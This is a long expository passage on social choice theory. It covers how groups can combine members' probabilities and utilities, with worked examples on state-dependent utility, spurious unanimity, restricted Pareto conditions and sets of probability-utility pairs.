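For the escape to work, the group would need state-dependent utilities and also a probability that its preferences determine. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to get both, which is to also ask how the person would rank acts if the states had specified probabilities. Suppose the woman in Tsakas's example says that if recovery had a 50% chance, she would pay at most about $1,220 for the policy. Because the question sets the probability, the low price must come from her utilities, and it implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery. Her actual limit of $10,000 then shows that she puts the chance of recovery at 10%.

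Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane apply their own version of this method to two-person groups in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*. They find that a Bayesian compromise satisfying weak Pareto exists only under very restrictive conditions, even when every utility may depend on the state.

Mongin proves a related result for groups of any size, requiring the group to respect unanimity in the hypothetical rankings as well as the actual ones. Everyone uses the same probabilities in the hypothetical rankings, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group must weight its members' utilities in the same proportions in every state. But for the actual rankings, it must give each member more weight in the states that member thinks likely. If Ann and Ben have equal overall weights, the ratio must be 9 to 1 in Ann's favour in state 1 and 9 to 1 in Ben's favour in state 2. No fixed proportion matches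 both, and changing the overall weights doesn't help unless Ann or Ben gets zero weight.

More generally, let member i have weight aᵢ in the actual rankings and bᵢ in the hypothetical ones. Then

bᵢ × p₀(s) = aᵢ × pᵢ(s)

for every member and for every state s in which the members' utilities are affinely independent. Across those states, the group must therefore share the relative odds of every member whose weights are not zero. Strong Pareto gives everyone a positive weight, so all the members must agree on these odds.

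This restriction does not apply to states in which people want the same thing. Suppose the quarry might also flood, and that after a flood Mara and Tomas would want exactly the same repairs. Mara puts the chances of a flood, a wet winter and a dry winter at 10%, 63% and 27%. Tomas puts them at 30%, 49% and 21%. They disagree about the flood, but both put the odds of wet against dry at 7 to 3 if there is no flood. The town can then average their probabilities to get 20%, 56% and 24%, and weight Mara's utility by 9/16 and Tomas's by 7/16 in the two winters without a flood. This compromise satisfies strong Pareto. No such compromise would be possible if they disagreed at all about the odds of wet against dry.

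A larger group can hold a belief that none of its members holds, without having a utility dictator. Mongin gives an example with three people and three states, in which each person rules out a different state and splits the probability evenly between the other two. The group gives each state a probability of one third, and no member is a utility dictator. As with Farah and the health board, this is possible only because the members' utilities are not independent.

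Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility weakens the paradox without removing it. A group might have to follow one member's beliefs about some events and one member's tastes in other events, with no dictator over the rest. People may also be unable to make sense of the hypothetical question of what they would prefer if they held a belief that isn't theirs. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say instead of what they do.

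### Newer ways to measure beliefs

*Belief Identification by Proxy* (Tsakas, 2026) replaces the hypothetical question with bets on a different event. Suppose the paralysed man is unknowingly in a trial of a promising drug, and his wife knows that he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. If he recovers, she does not care whether he took the drug or the placebo, so money is worth the same to her in both cases. The same is true if he stays paralysed. Bets on whether he got the placebo, made conditional on his health, can therefore reveal her beliefs.

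Suppose these bets show that she assigns a 20% chance to his having taken the placebo if he recovers, and 60% if he does not. Let R be her overall probability that he recovers in the trial. Since the placebo has a 50% chance, 0.2 × R + 0.6 × (1 − R) = 0.5, so R is 25%. Her probability that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives 10%, her probability that he recovers without the drug.

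If there is no trial, the experimenter can tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. The method still assumes that she does not care about the proxy once she knows her husband's condition, and her choices can't test this assumption. It would fail for a drug with bad side effects, for example. But the experimenter can look for a proxy that suits the case, which makes the assumption easier to defend than state-independence. The woman must also update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, or the experimenter needs further data to correct for her errors. The proxy must have at least as many possible values as there are states, which is easy with two states and much harder with thousands.

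Other methods also use more than ordinary choices among acts. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) obtains a unique prior from people's plans for which actions and bets to choose after receiving different information. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that one can recover a unique utility if the decision maker also ranks policies across different populations, for example by choosing which of two cities should get a programme.

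Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle (2026) point out in *Belief Identification in Populations* that anonymous data from a population raise a further difficulty. Suppose three people give three states the probabilities (10%, 30%, 60%), (30%, 60%, 10%) and (60%, 10%, 30%). Another three give them (10%, 60%, 30%), (30%, 10%, 60%) and (60%, 30%, 10%). For any one state, both groups give the answers 10%, 30% and 60%, yet no one in the first group has the same beliefs as anyone in the second. A linear pool gives the same result for both groups, so anonymous data are enough for a learner that only needs the average. But the learner could not tell which beliefs go with which utilities, and whether a compromise like the health board's exists depends on that pairing.

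### What a learner assumes

Ordinary choices, however many a learner observes, don't determine how to separate beliefs from utilities, so a learner that sees only those choices has to make an assumption. If it assumes state-independence, it will mistake strong feelings about a state for confidence that the state will occur, and then average that confidence into the population's forecast. For Ann and Ben, it would infer a sharp disagreement about the facts and reject the project, while a learner that assumed a shared belief would infer a difference in tastes and accept it.

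The split matters because the learner averages probabilities and utilities separately. A learner that averaged people's expected utilities would give the project 7 under either assumption, as long as it did not rescale anyone's utilities before averaging. So a designer who wants a separate average of beliefs, perhaps to correct it with better forecasts, needs separate evidence of what people believe. Asking them may be enough if they have no reason to misreport their beliefs.

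The assumption does little harm when people have no stake in the answer, but it is riskier for questions such as who will win an election. Tsakas gives the example of an experimenter who wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans really expect different winners. Each side might bet on its own candidate because it expects that candidate to win, or because it would enjoy the money more if that candidate won.

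## Which unanimous preferences deserve respect

Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, and values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling the duel off at 0. The duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 to each of them, so both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues use this example against the Pareto condition, which requires society to prefer the duel too. The two men cannot both have an 85% chance of winning, and either would call the duel off if he accepted the other's forecast.

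If a group may ignore agreements of this kind, it can average its members' beliefs and utilities. But someone then has to decide which agreements to ignore, and on what grounds.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an observer who ranks options on a group's behalf. The observer must justify the ranking using only the members' preferences and the reasons behind them. Mongin argues that a preference alone does not justify a ranking, because people may have overlooked some of an option's effects or may simply like the option. The observer must therefore rely on the members' reasons, and if these conflict, the observer has no basis for following the shared preference.

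In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens of the poor country expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and they welcome that. The others expect only a little more convenience, and they want the old way of life to survive. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it. He does not conclude that it should refuse, either. Gilboa and colleagues likewise argue only that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel.

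Such agreements are common. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people who have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree about infinitely many pairs of acts. At the quarry, the council could pump the water out after a wet winter and pipe it in after a dry one. Mara and Tomas both prefer to leave the quarry alone, she by 0.7 to 0.3 and he by 0.8 to 0.2, because they want opposite outcomes and each expects to get their own. People can also spuriously agree on a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all back a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters are with it.

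Mongin applies the argument even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, proposes that the observer consider people's whole perspectives as well as their reasons.

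This objection seems too broad. Neighbours who swap a tent for a bicycle also have opposite reasons, and few people would see anything wrong with the swap. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) offers a narrower objection. It objects to trade based on incompatible beliefs, because somebody may be mistaken, but accepts trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong. This still covers the duel and is enough to block the impossibility proofs, which rely on disagreements about probability.

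### Respecting agreement where people share a probability

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto condition only to *lotteries*, which are acts for which everyone assigns the same probability to each outcome. Tossing a coin to choose between the lake and the cliffs is a lottery if everyone thinks the coin is fair, but leaving the quarry open is not, because Mara and Tomas disagree about the winter. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. It does not apply to the duel, to Ann and Ben's project or to the health board's plans A and B.

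Suppose that the members and the group all follow subjective expected utility in Savage's framework. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted condition then holds exactly when two things are true:

- The group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.
- The group's probability is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since lotteries are gambles whose odds everyone accepts. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't involve events whose probabilities people dispute. The proof has three steps.

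First, suppose every member thinks an event is 50% likely. One act gives the lake if the event occurs and the cliffs if it does not, and another act does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two acts, so the group must be indifferent too. If the group prefers one outcome to the other, it must also think the event is 50% likely.

Second, suppose that Mara gives 70% both to a wet winter and to a late frost, while Tomas gives 20% to each. The group must then consider the two equally likely. To see why, suppose it gave the wet winter 50% and the frost 40%. Toss a fair coin, and define a new event that occurs if the coin lands heads and the winter is dry, or if it lands tails and there is a late frost. The probabilities of this event are:

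- Mara: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%
- Tomas: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%
- The group: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 45%

This contradicts the first step. (The proof does not need an actual coin. It assumes that people can divide events as finely as they like, which guarantees that an event with these probabilities exists.)

The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The third step uses coins with other odds to show that the group must also respect mixtures. For example, if every member's probability for one event is halfway between their probabilities for two others, the group's must be halfway as well. As in Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum behaves this way. The weights add to 1 because the members and the group are certain that some state will occur.

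The restricted condition therefore permits the procedure that overruled Ann and Ben, and even requires something close to it. Howard Raiffa, who first illustrated the problem with a panel of experts, also thought the averages gave the right answer.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the group may weight its members differently for beliefs and for utilities, or give one person all the weight in both. Weights can also be negative. The health board could give Dana a weight of 1.25 and Eli −0.25, which would put the chance of growth at 5%, below both Dana's 10% and Eli's 30%. Gilboa and colleagues note that further conditions, adapted from Harsanyi and Mongin, make all the weights positive. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines the restricted condition with others that also determine how to scale the utilities.

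Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason to want such a result. They feared that if aggregation were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own voters. Their theorem shows that compromises exist, which removes that excuse, but it does not require anyone to choose one.

### Agreement that comes from ignorance

People can agree on both probabilities and tastes and still be wrong in a way that an outsider could detect. Mongin shows this with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls (zero or two).

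Both people answer 10%. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so the observer can infer that both balls were white. The number is therefore certainly even, although both people think this is unlikely and any linear pool of their answers gives 10%.

Mongin had considered a stricter rule than the restricted Pareto condition. Under that rule, a unanimous preference binds the observer only if people agree on both the probability rankings and the utility rankings behind it. He showed that an observer who follows this rule and maximizes expected utility must still accept every unanimous judgment that an event is more likely than not, so the rule gives the wrong answer for the urn.

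The problem would disappear if the two people heard each other's answers, since each would then work out what the other had drawn. It arises when people have different private information, do not share their conclusions with each other, and report only those conclusions to the observer. All three conditions could easily hold when a system surveys people one at a time.

Pivato and Tchouante aim a similar example directly at the restricted Pareto condition. Its structure fits a search for a lost hiker, who is either in the centre of a park or in one of its three corners. Two searchers and a coordinator each receive a different tip:

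| | What the tip leaves possible | Chance of a corner | Chance of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First searcher | north corner or centre | 75% | 25% |
| Second searcher | east corner or centre | 75% | 25% |
| Coordinator | west corner or centre | 75% | 25% |

The searchers can search either all the corners or the centre. Both want to find the hiker and think there is a 75% chance that the hiker is in a corner, so the restricted condition requires the group to search the corners. But any two of the tips together show that the hiker is in the centre.

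The searchers have different corners in mind, and their figures match only because neither has the other's tip. Pivato and Tchouante, following Mongin and Pivato, call this *complementary ignorance*. They point out that anyone who knew the searchers' beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition could also have combined the tips, since each searcher gives two of the corners no chance. An equal-weight linear pool loses this information. It leaves the centre at 25% and gives 37.5% each to the north and east corners, although each of those corners has been ruled out by one of the searchers. A geometric pool, which Dietrich obtained in a 2021 variant of the theorem, would put the hiker in the centre.

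### Fixing values without fixing beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem should not settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and what it should value, which is a question of ethics. They therefore propose a separate Pareto condition for each.

For values, they use events whose probabilities hardly depend on anyone's opinions. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can agree on the probabilities for a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it was spun. Let x be the water level in the quarry next spring, as a fraction of the quarry's depth. Mara thinks high levels are more likely, with probability density 2x, and Tomas thinks low levels are more likely, with density 2(1 − x). The table gives their probabilities that a particular decimal digit of x will be between 0 and 4.

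| | Mara | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 25% | 75% |
| Second digit | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Third digit | 49.75% | 50.25% |

They disagree strongly about the first digit but almost agree about the third, and their disagreement becomes arbitrarily small for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante call this *almost-objective uncertainty*.

Their condition concerns pairs of acts that depend on ever later digits of a quantity, such as the water level in a quarry. If everyone eventually prefers one act to the other, the group must not eventually have the opposite preference. As long as there are at least two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. In the limit, each act becomes a lottery whose odds everyone agrees on, so Harsanyi's argument applies again. These acts are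 artificial, but a group that follows expected utility must use the same utility function for them as for its real decisions.

The condition does not constrain the group's beliefs, because these acts give no information about anyone's beliefs. It also avoids complementary ignorance. If Mara learned that the level would be above one half, she would still give the third digit a 49.8% chance of being between 0 and 4. Private information barely affects such probabilities, so it cannot create false agreement about them.

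For beliefs, Pivato and Tchouante use acts with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. For example, two plans might each deliver either a hospital or nothing, so choosing between them only requires judging which is more likely to deliver the hospital. If the group must respect unanimity about such pairs, its belief must lie in the *convex hull* of the members' beliefs, meaning that it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. A similar result holds for people who have sets of beliefs. This condition does not constrain the group's utility.

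The urn is still a problem for the condition on beliefs. If both people would rather bet on an odd number of white balls, the group must do so too, and it will lose. A designer can avoid this by adopting only the condition on values and choosing the group's belief another way, such as by pooling evidence or following the best forecasters. The group's values would still come from its members, although some members could have zero weight.

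Pivato and Tchouante also show which part of the restricted condition constrains beliefs. If the condition applies only when the group assigns the same probabilities as its members, the first step of the earlier proof fails, because the group no longer has to accept a unanimous 50%. The result for utilities still holds, but the one for beliefs does not. This version of the condition is simpler than the one with digits, but the search is a counterexample to it too, because the coordinator shares the searchers' 75%.

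### How much a small tolerance helps

Another option is to keep the full Pareto condition but allow small violations, as Nascimento does. In many common settings, such as lotteries over a finite number of outcomes, the earlier limit becomes exact:

distance from the nearest weighted sum = ½ × the largest violation,

where the weights cannot be negative, the distance is the largest gap between the group's utility and that sum, and violations are measured in the group's utility.

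If people's tastes are close, a small tolerance is enough to avoid a probability dictator. In one of Nascimento's examples, with the tolerance set at 0.1, two people value three prizes and assign probabilities to three states as follows:

| | Utilities of the prizes | Probabilities of the states |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.15, 0.025, 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% |
| Person 2 | 0.1, −0.025, 1 | 25%, 25%, 50% |

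These numbers satisfy Mongin's independence conditions, so the exact Pareto condition would require a dictator over both beliefs and utilities. But if the group uses Person 1's utilities and averages the two beliefs, it scores every act within 0.05 of the mean of the two people's scores, so no violation of the Pareto condition exceeds 0.1. Person 1 is still a utility dictator, but Person 2 loses little because the two have such similar tastes.

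Tolerance helps much less with the duel. If the group averages the two men's utilities, it values the duel at −2, whoever wins, and calling it off at 0. Its violation is therefore 2, the whole distance between its best and worst outcomes. Nascimento notes that a tolerance that large would permit any ranking.

Tolerance also gives individuals little protection. In another of Nascimento's examples, the group adopts one member's utility and ignores the other's. This violates strong Pareto, but it satisfies the tolerant version for any tolerance above zero.

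Nascimento also combines tolerance with restricted forms of unanimity, using separate limits for utilities and beliefs. Suppose the group never gives an event a probability more than 2 percentage points below the lowest that any member gives it. Then some linear pool of the members' beliefs is within 2 points of the group's belief on every event. This would not help the observer of the urn, who knows that an odd number of white balls is impossible although both people give it a 90% probability.

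### Whose expectations should count

All these restrictions allow a group to reject Ann and Ben's project, although both of them want it. Whether it should do so depends on how it judges an act. It can judge acts *ex ante*, by the expectations that people have for themselves, or *ex post*, by adding up people's utilities for each outcome and applying a belief of its own:

ex ante score = a₁ × EU₁(f) + … + aₙ × EUₙ(f)

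ex post score = the sum, over all states s, of p₀(s) × [a₁ × u₁(f(s)) + … + aₙ × uₙ(f(s))]

Here EU₁ is person 1's expected utility under their own probabilities, and p₀ is the group's probability. With equal weights, Ann and Ben's project scores 7 ex ante and −5 ex post.

One argument for the ex post score does not require forecasting which state will occur. In every state, one person gains 10 and the other loses 20, so it is clear beforehand that the losses will exceed the gains. The project looks attractive only because each person expects to be the winner.

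Mongin rejects the ex ante Pareto condition, but he also has two objections to the ex post approach. First, its defenders do not explain where the group's probability should come from. Second, no outcome is ever really final, a point he takes from the philosopher John Broome and others. For example, a lake could turn out to be clean or full of algae, so a preference for a lake over cliffs already depends on a forecast. If differing forecasts make a unanimous preference suspect, unanimous preferences about outcomes can be suspect too.

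In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) describe a case that favours the ex ante approach. A father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in the next school test. Each child values only their own years at university and puts their own chance of winning at one third. The contest is therefore worth about 2.7 years to each, so both prefer the certain three. Judged ex post, the contest is better whoever wins, because it provides eight years in total instead of six.

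Ceron and Vergopoulos think it would be as odd to insist on the contest as to approve the duel. They consider it paternalistic to set aside people's own beliefs. They also ask why society should have to follow expected utility if it does not trust the beliefs of individuals who follow it. But part of the appeal of the two shorter degrees may be that they treat the children equally, which has nothing to do with respecting their forecasts.

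They propose a compromise in which the group must prefer an act only if everyone prefers it and the group also considers its outcome at least as good in every state. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to the rule

score = γ × ex ante score + (1 − γ) × ex post score,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower γ means a more paternalistic group. With equal weights, the rule approves Ann and Ben's project if γ is above 5/12. It forbids the duel if γ is below about 0.95 and funds two shorter degrees if γ is above 0.75, so any value in between gives the intuitive answer in both cases. However, if each duellist were 95% sure of winning, the rule would approve the duel for any γ above 0.74, and no value would give both answers. People could thus win approval for a harmful plan by being more overconfident.

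Financial markets provide a stronger case for deferring to people. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, considers two investors who both know they are trading purely because their beliefs differ. He asks when society should try to stop them if nobody else bears any cost. He also asks why differences in belief should matter to policy when other causes of differing attitudes to risk do not.

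*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives this position a formal defence, using three requirements for a regulator:

- It should not object to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it has no objection to several unrelated trades, each between people with identical beliefs, it should not object when they take place side by side.
- If it has no objection to two unrelated trades side by side, it should not object to either alone.

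Only a regulator that permits every trade meets all three requirements, so anyone who wants to forbid some bets has to reject one of them, even though each looks harmless.

The no-betting condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler permits more than the restricted Pareto condition does. Under it, a unanimous preference counts if there is a single belief, even one nobody holds, that would lead everyone to the same choice. There is no such belief for the duel, because each man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning. There is none for the quarry either, because Mara prefers to leave it open only if a wet winter is more than 60% likely, and Tomas only if it is less than 40% likely. But if the playing field were worth 0.45 to each of them instead of 0.6, both would prefer the open quarry if they believed a wet winter was 50% likely. Their agreement would then count, even though their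 actual beliefs are 70% and 20%.

The condition also blocks the proof about Dana and Eli's health board. That proof added a small extra chance of a hospital to plan A, so that both of them strictly preferred it to plan B. With an extra 1 percentage point, Dana would prefer plan A only if the chance of growth were below 16.7%, and Eli only if it were above 23.3%, so no shared belief can justify their agreement. A shared belief can justify it only once the extra chance exceeds 1.5 points, the same threshold above which a board that uses the averages prefers plan A.

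Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the condition may be too narrow for people who cannot settle on a single probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when people share a set of probabilities, a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes.

These tests all require knowing something about why people agree, and Duffie doubts that regulators could find out. They would have to distinguish bets on differing beliefs from trades that reduce risk or supply a buyer when someone needs to sell. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2015) about Duffie's work explains that having to guess customers' motives would slow trading and make risks harder to manage, so a rule meant to reduce risk could increase it.

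A machine that learns from choices has the same difficulty. Ann and Ben's choices also fit a shared belief with state-dependent tastes, so they may agree about the odds and want different things. In that case, even the restricted Pareto condition would apply, and the group would have to respect their agreement. Mongin leaves state-dependent utility out of his analysis, but a learner designed to discount spurious agreement has to account for it, because choices alone do not show which agreements are spurious.

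## Replacing one compromise with a set

The weaker unanimity conditions let a group keep a single probability and a single utility. Another option is to replace this pair with a set of probability-utility pairs. The group then ranks one act above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every pair in the set. It may be unable to rank two acts even though each member has a clear preference between them.

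The philosopher Isaac Levi (1982) argues in *Conflict and Social Agency* that such a group can be rational. Many decision theorists would disagree, because they think a rational agent settles its conflicts before it chooses. Levi uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a son torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The son has to do something, but he need not believe that his choice is best, all things considered. Levi thinks the same is true of groups. On his reading, Arrow's conditions rule out every way of resolving a conflict between citizens, and a contradiction follows only because Arrow insists that society resolve it anyway.

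### Every belief with every taste

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two allies, George and Tony, who must decide together what to do about a war. They have the same utilities but different probabilities. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last, while Tony ranks them in the reverse order. Levi proposes that they start by suspending judgment, since otherwise each would be assuming what is in dispute. Both men's probabilities then count as *permissible*, and so does every weighted average of the two.

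Levi calls an option *E-admissible* if it is the best available option under at least one permissible probability and utility. The group may choose any E-admissible option, but no others.

The averages matter for the phased withdrawal. If each man's favourite scores 1, his least favourite 0 and the withdrawal 0.6, neither man ranks the withdrawal first, so it fails the test when only their own two probabilities are permissible. But with an equal average, the two extreme options score 0.5 each and the withdrawal is best. If the withdrawal scored 0.4 for both men, no average could make it best, because one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. Levi calls such an option "second worst". He thinks a group should be free to choose a good compromise but not a second-worst one, and this is one of his main reasons for including the averages.

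When people also differ in their utilities, Levi averages those too and allows every combination. For two people, the permissible pairs are

p = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ and u = βu₁ + (1 − β)u₂,

where α and β can each be any number from 0 to 1. Because α and β vary separately, the set includes one person's belief joined to the other's utility.

On the health board, Dana has P = 0.1 and U = 0.1, and Eli has P = 0.3 and U = 0.4. These are the numbers for Dick and Jane in the original example by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish. Levi's set is the entire box between these two points, including the two other corners, which are pairs of values that nobody on the board holds.

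E-admissibility now permits a plan that both Dana and Eli reject. If plan A has its extra 1 percentage point chance of a hospital, both prefer it to plan B. But Dana's belief combined with Eli's utility still gives 0.0735 for A and 0.0935 for B. Plan B is best for that pair, so the board may choose it.

Levi accepts this result and defends it by weakening the Pareto condition. Under his proposal, which Metschl describes as *robust Pareto unanimity*, a shared preference binds the group only if each person would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. The duel fails this test, and so does the preference for plan A, because Dana would prefer plan B by 0.02 if she shared Eli's belief. The preference for plan A would be robust only if the plan's extra chance of a hospital exceeded 3 percentage points, twice the threshold under the no-betting condition. Metschl objects that people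 may see no reason to judge a plan by a forecast they are convinced is wrong.

Levi also argues that learning that people's tastes differ shouldn't rule out probabilities that would otherwise be permissible. If Dana and Eli had the same tastes, every P between 0.1 and 0.3 would be permissible. In *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997), he notes that the Pareto condition itself leads to this result when two people share a utility. If the board then discovered that Eli likes clinics more than Dana does, it would have no new evidence about whether the town will grow, so Levi sees no reason for P = 0.2 to stop being permissible.

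The argument is strong if the set is supposed to describe what the board believes, but weaker if it only records which choices the members agree on. Levi later traced his disagreement with his critics to the question of how far belief and value can be separated.

### Keeping only the pairs that preserve agreement

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish instead keep a pair only if it preserves every strict preference that the members share. For Dana and Eli, the 1989 theorem leaves just their own two pairs. The set contains no points between those two, so it is not convex or even connected. Neither Dana nor Eli is a dictator, because the board prefers one plan to another only if both of them do.

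The set has a weaker property, *conditional convexity*. If two of its pairs share a probability, it also contains every pair with that probability and a mixture of their utilities. Likewise, if two pairs share a utility, it contains every pair with that utility and a mixture of their probabilities. Averaging is harmless only in these two cases. Dana and Eli share neither a probability nor a utility, so nothing needs to be added to their two pairs.

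Suppose Kim has Dana's belief and Eli's utility, while Leo has Eli's belief and Dana's utility. A board could consist of Dana and Eli, Kim and Leo, or all four. Comparing these three boards shows how much depends on who holds which combination of belief and utility.

| Board | Members' (P, U) | Plan A with 1 extra point, or plan B? | Pairs that preserve all agreements | Levi's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
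| Dana and Eli | (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4) | both prefer A | their own two | whole box |
| Kim and Leo | (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.1) | both prefer B | their own two | whole box |
| All four | all four corners | two against two | whole box | whole box |

For the board of four, conditional convexity puts the whole box in the set. Dana and Kim share a belief, so the left edge between them belongs to the set. Eli and Leo share the other belief, which adds the right edge. Each point on the left edge has the same utility as a point on the right edge, and the lines joining these matching points cover the rest of the box.

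Levi's set is therefore the right one for the board of four, even by his critics' standard. His construction gives the same set for the other two boards, although one unanimously prefers plan A and the other unanimously prefers plan B. The construction keeps the range of beliefs and the range of tastes but discards which belief goes with which taste.

Nau (2006) observes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that separate sets of this kind arise naturally, since analysts often assess probabilities and utilities independently. He adds that the approach lacks a compelling axiomatic basis. A learner that estimated a population's beliefs from one survey and its tastes from another could not distinguish the three boards.

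### Why the middle is missing

Nau explains the gap between Dana and Eli by allowing utilities to depend on the state. Each person has a list of values for getting a building in one state and nothing in the other, and each value is a probability times a utility.

| | Hospital if the town grows | Hospital if not | Clinic if the town grows | Clinic if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
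| Eli | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Midpoint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.185 |

Averaging whole rows is the same as averaging Dana's and Eli's expected utilities, so it never reverses a preference they share. The averages of the two rows form a line segment, which is convex. But at the midpoint, the clinic's utility is 0.065 / 0.2 = 0.325 if the town grows and 0.185 / 0.8 = 0.23 if it does not, so no single utility for the clinic fits both cases. The same is true everywhere on the segment except at its ends.

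The set of permitted pairs is thus the part of a convex set in which utilities are state-independent. We can plot P and U on the floor of a room and let height be the value of a clinic if the town grows. State-independence requires the height to be P × U, which gives a curved surface. The segment from Dana to Eli touches the surface at both ends and passes above it in between. At the midpoint the gap is 0.065 − 0.05 = 0.015, which is the error from using averages to compare plans A and B. The segment from Kim to Leo passes below the surface by the same amount. With all four people, the convex set is a solid with four corners, and it contains the whole patch of surface above the box.

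In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) treat a row like Dana's as a joint probability distribution over states and outcomes, and show that state-independence then amounts to statistical independence. If two variables are independent under each of two distributions, they usually become dependent when the distributions are mixed. This is why mixing Dana's row with Eli's makes the clinic's value depend on the town's growth.

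Nau also finds that the usual axioms do not guarantee a representation by pairs. The standard state-independence axiom extends a preference between two outcomes from one event to others. This is enough to separate probability from utility when a person's preferences are complete. But an agent with incomplete preferences may have few to extend, and the axiom then ensures only that at least one state-independent pair fits. In one of Nau's examples, the axioms guarantee an option an expected utility of only 0.5, although every pair that fits the stated preferences gives it at least 0.564. Nau proves that a set of pairs represents the preferences exactly under a stronger axiom, which extends preferences between outcomes even when the outcomes are mixed with other options.

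Dana and Eli's two-point set is also fragile. Suppose the board decides that a clinic is better than an 11% chance of a hospital. Dana disagrees, since she values the clinic at 0.1, so her pair drops out and the board has to follow Eli in everything. If the board also decides that a clinic is worse than a 39% chance of a hospital, Eli's pair drops out too. Nau shows that any finite list of further weak preferences that excludes one of the pairs leaves either the other pair alone or no pair at all. The board can avoid a dictator only by leaving open the questions on which Dana and Eli differ.

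### From a set to a choice

*Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups* (Seidenfeld, 2012) uses a medical example to compare rules for choosing. Two doctors want the same thing for a patient who may have an allergy. One drug works only if the patient has it, and the other works only if the patient does not. Under a third plan, the doctors accept a small loss, 0.01, to find out whether a weather event has happened in China, then give the first drug if it has and the second if it has not.

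The first doctor puts the chance of the allergy at 40% and of the weather event at 20%. The second doctor says 60% and 80%. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy.

| | No-allergy drug | Allergy drug | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second doctor | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Neither doctor would choose the weather plan, but the Pareto condition does not exclude it, since there is no single alternative that both consider better. What happens next depends on the rule and the set:

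- E-admissibility permits only the two drugs if the set contains just the doctors' own probabilities.
- If the set also contains every average of them, E-admissibility permits all three options.
- *Maximality* permits an option unless some other option is better under every probability in the set. It permits all three.
- *Gamma-maximin* picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. It selects the weather plan.

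Seidenfeld concludes that a group should preserve unanimous judgments that an option is unacceptable, not just unanimous comparisons between two options. He therefore builds the group's set from the members' own probabilities, without adding averages of them. This goes further than the 1989 argument, which allowed averages for people who share a utility.

Leaving out the averages has a drawback. E-admissibility then rules out George and Tony's phased withdrawal even when it scores 0.6 for both of them, although both would prefer it to a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 0.5 to each. Both doctors would likewise prefer the weather plan to a coin toss between the drugs, but for a worse reason, since each expects the weather in China to favour the drug he or she already prefers.

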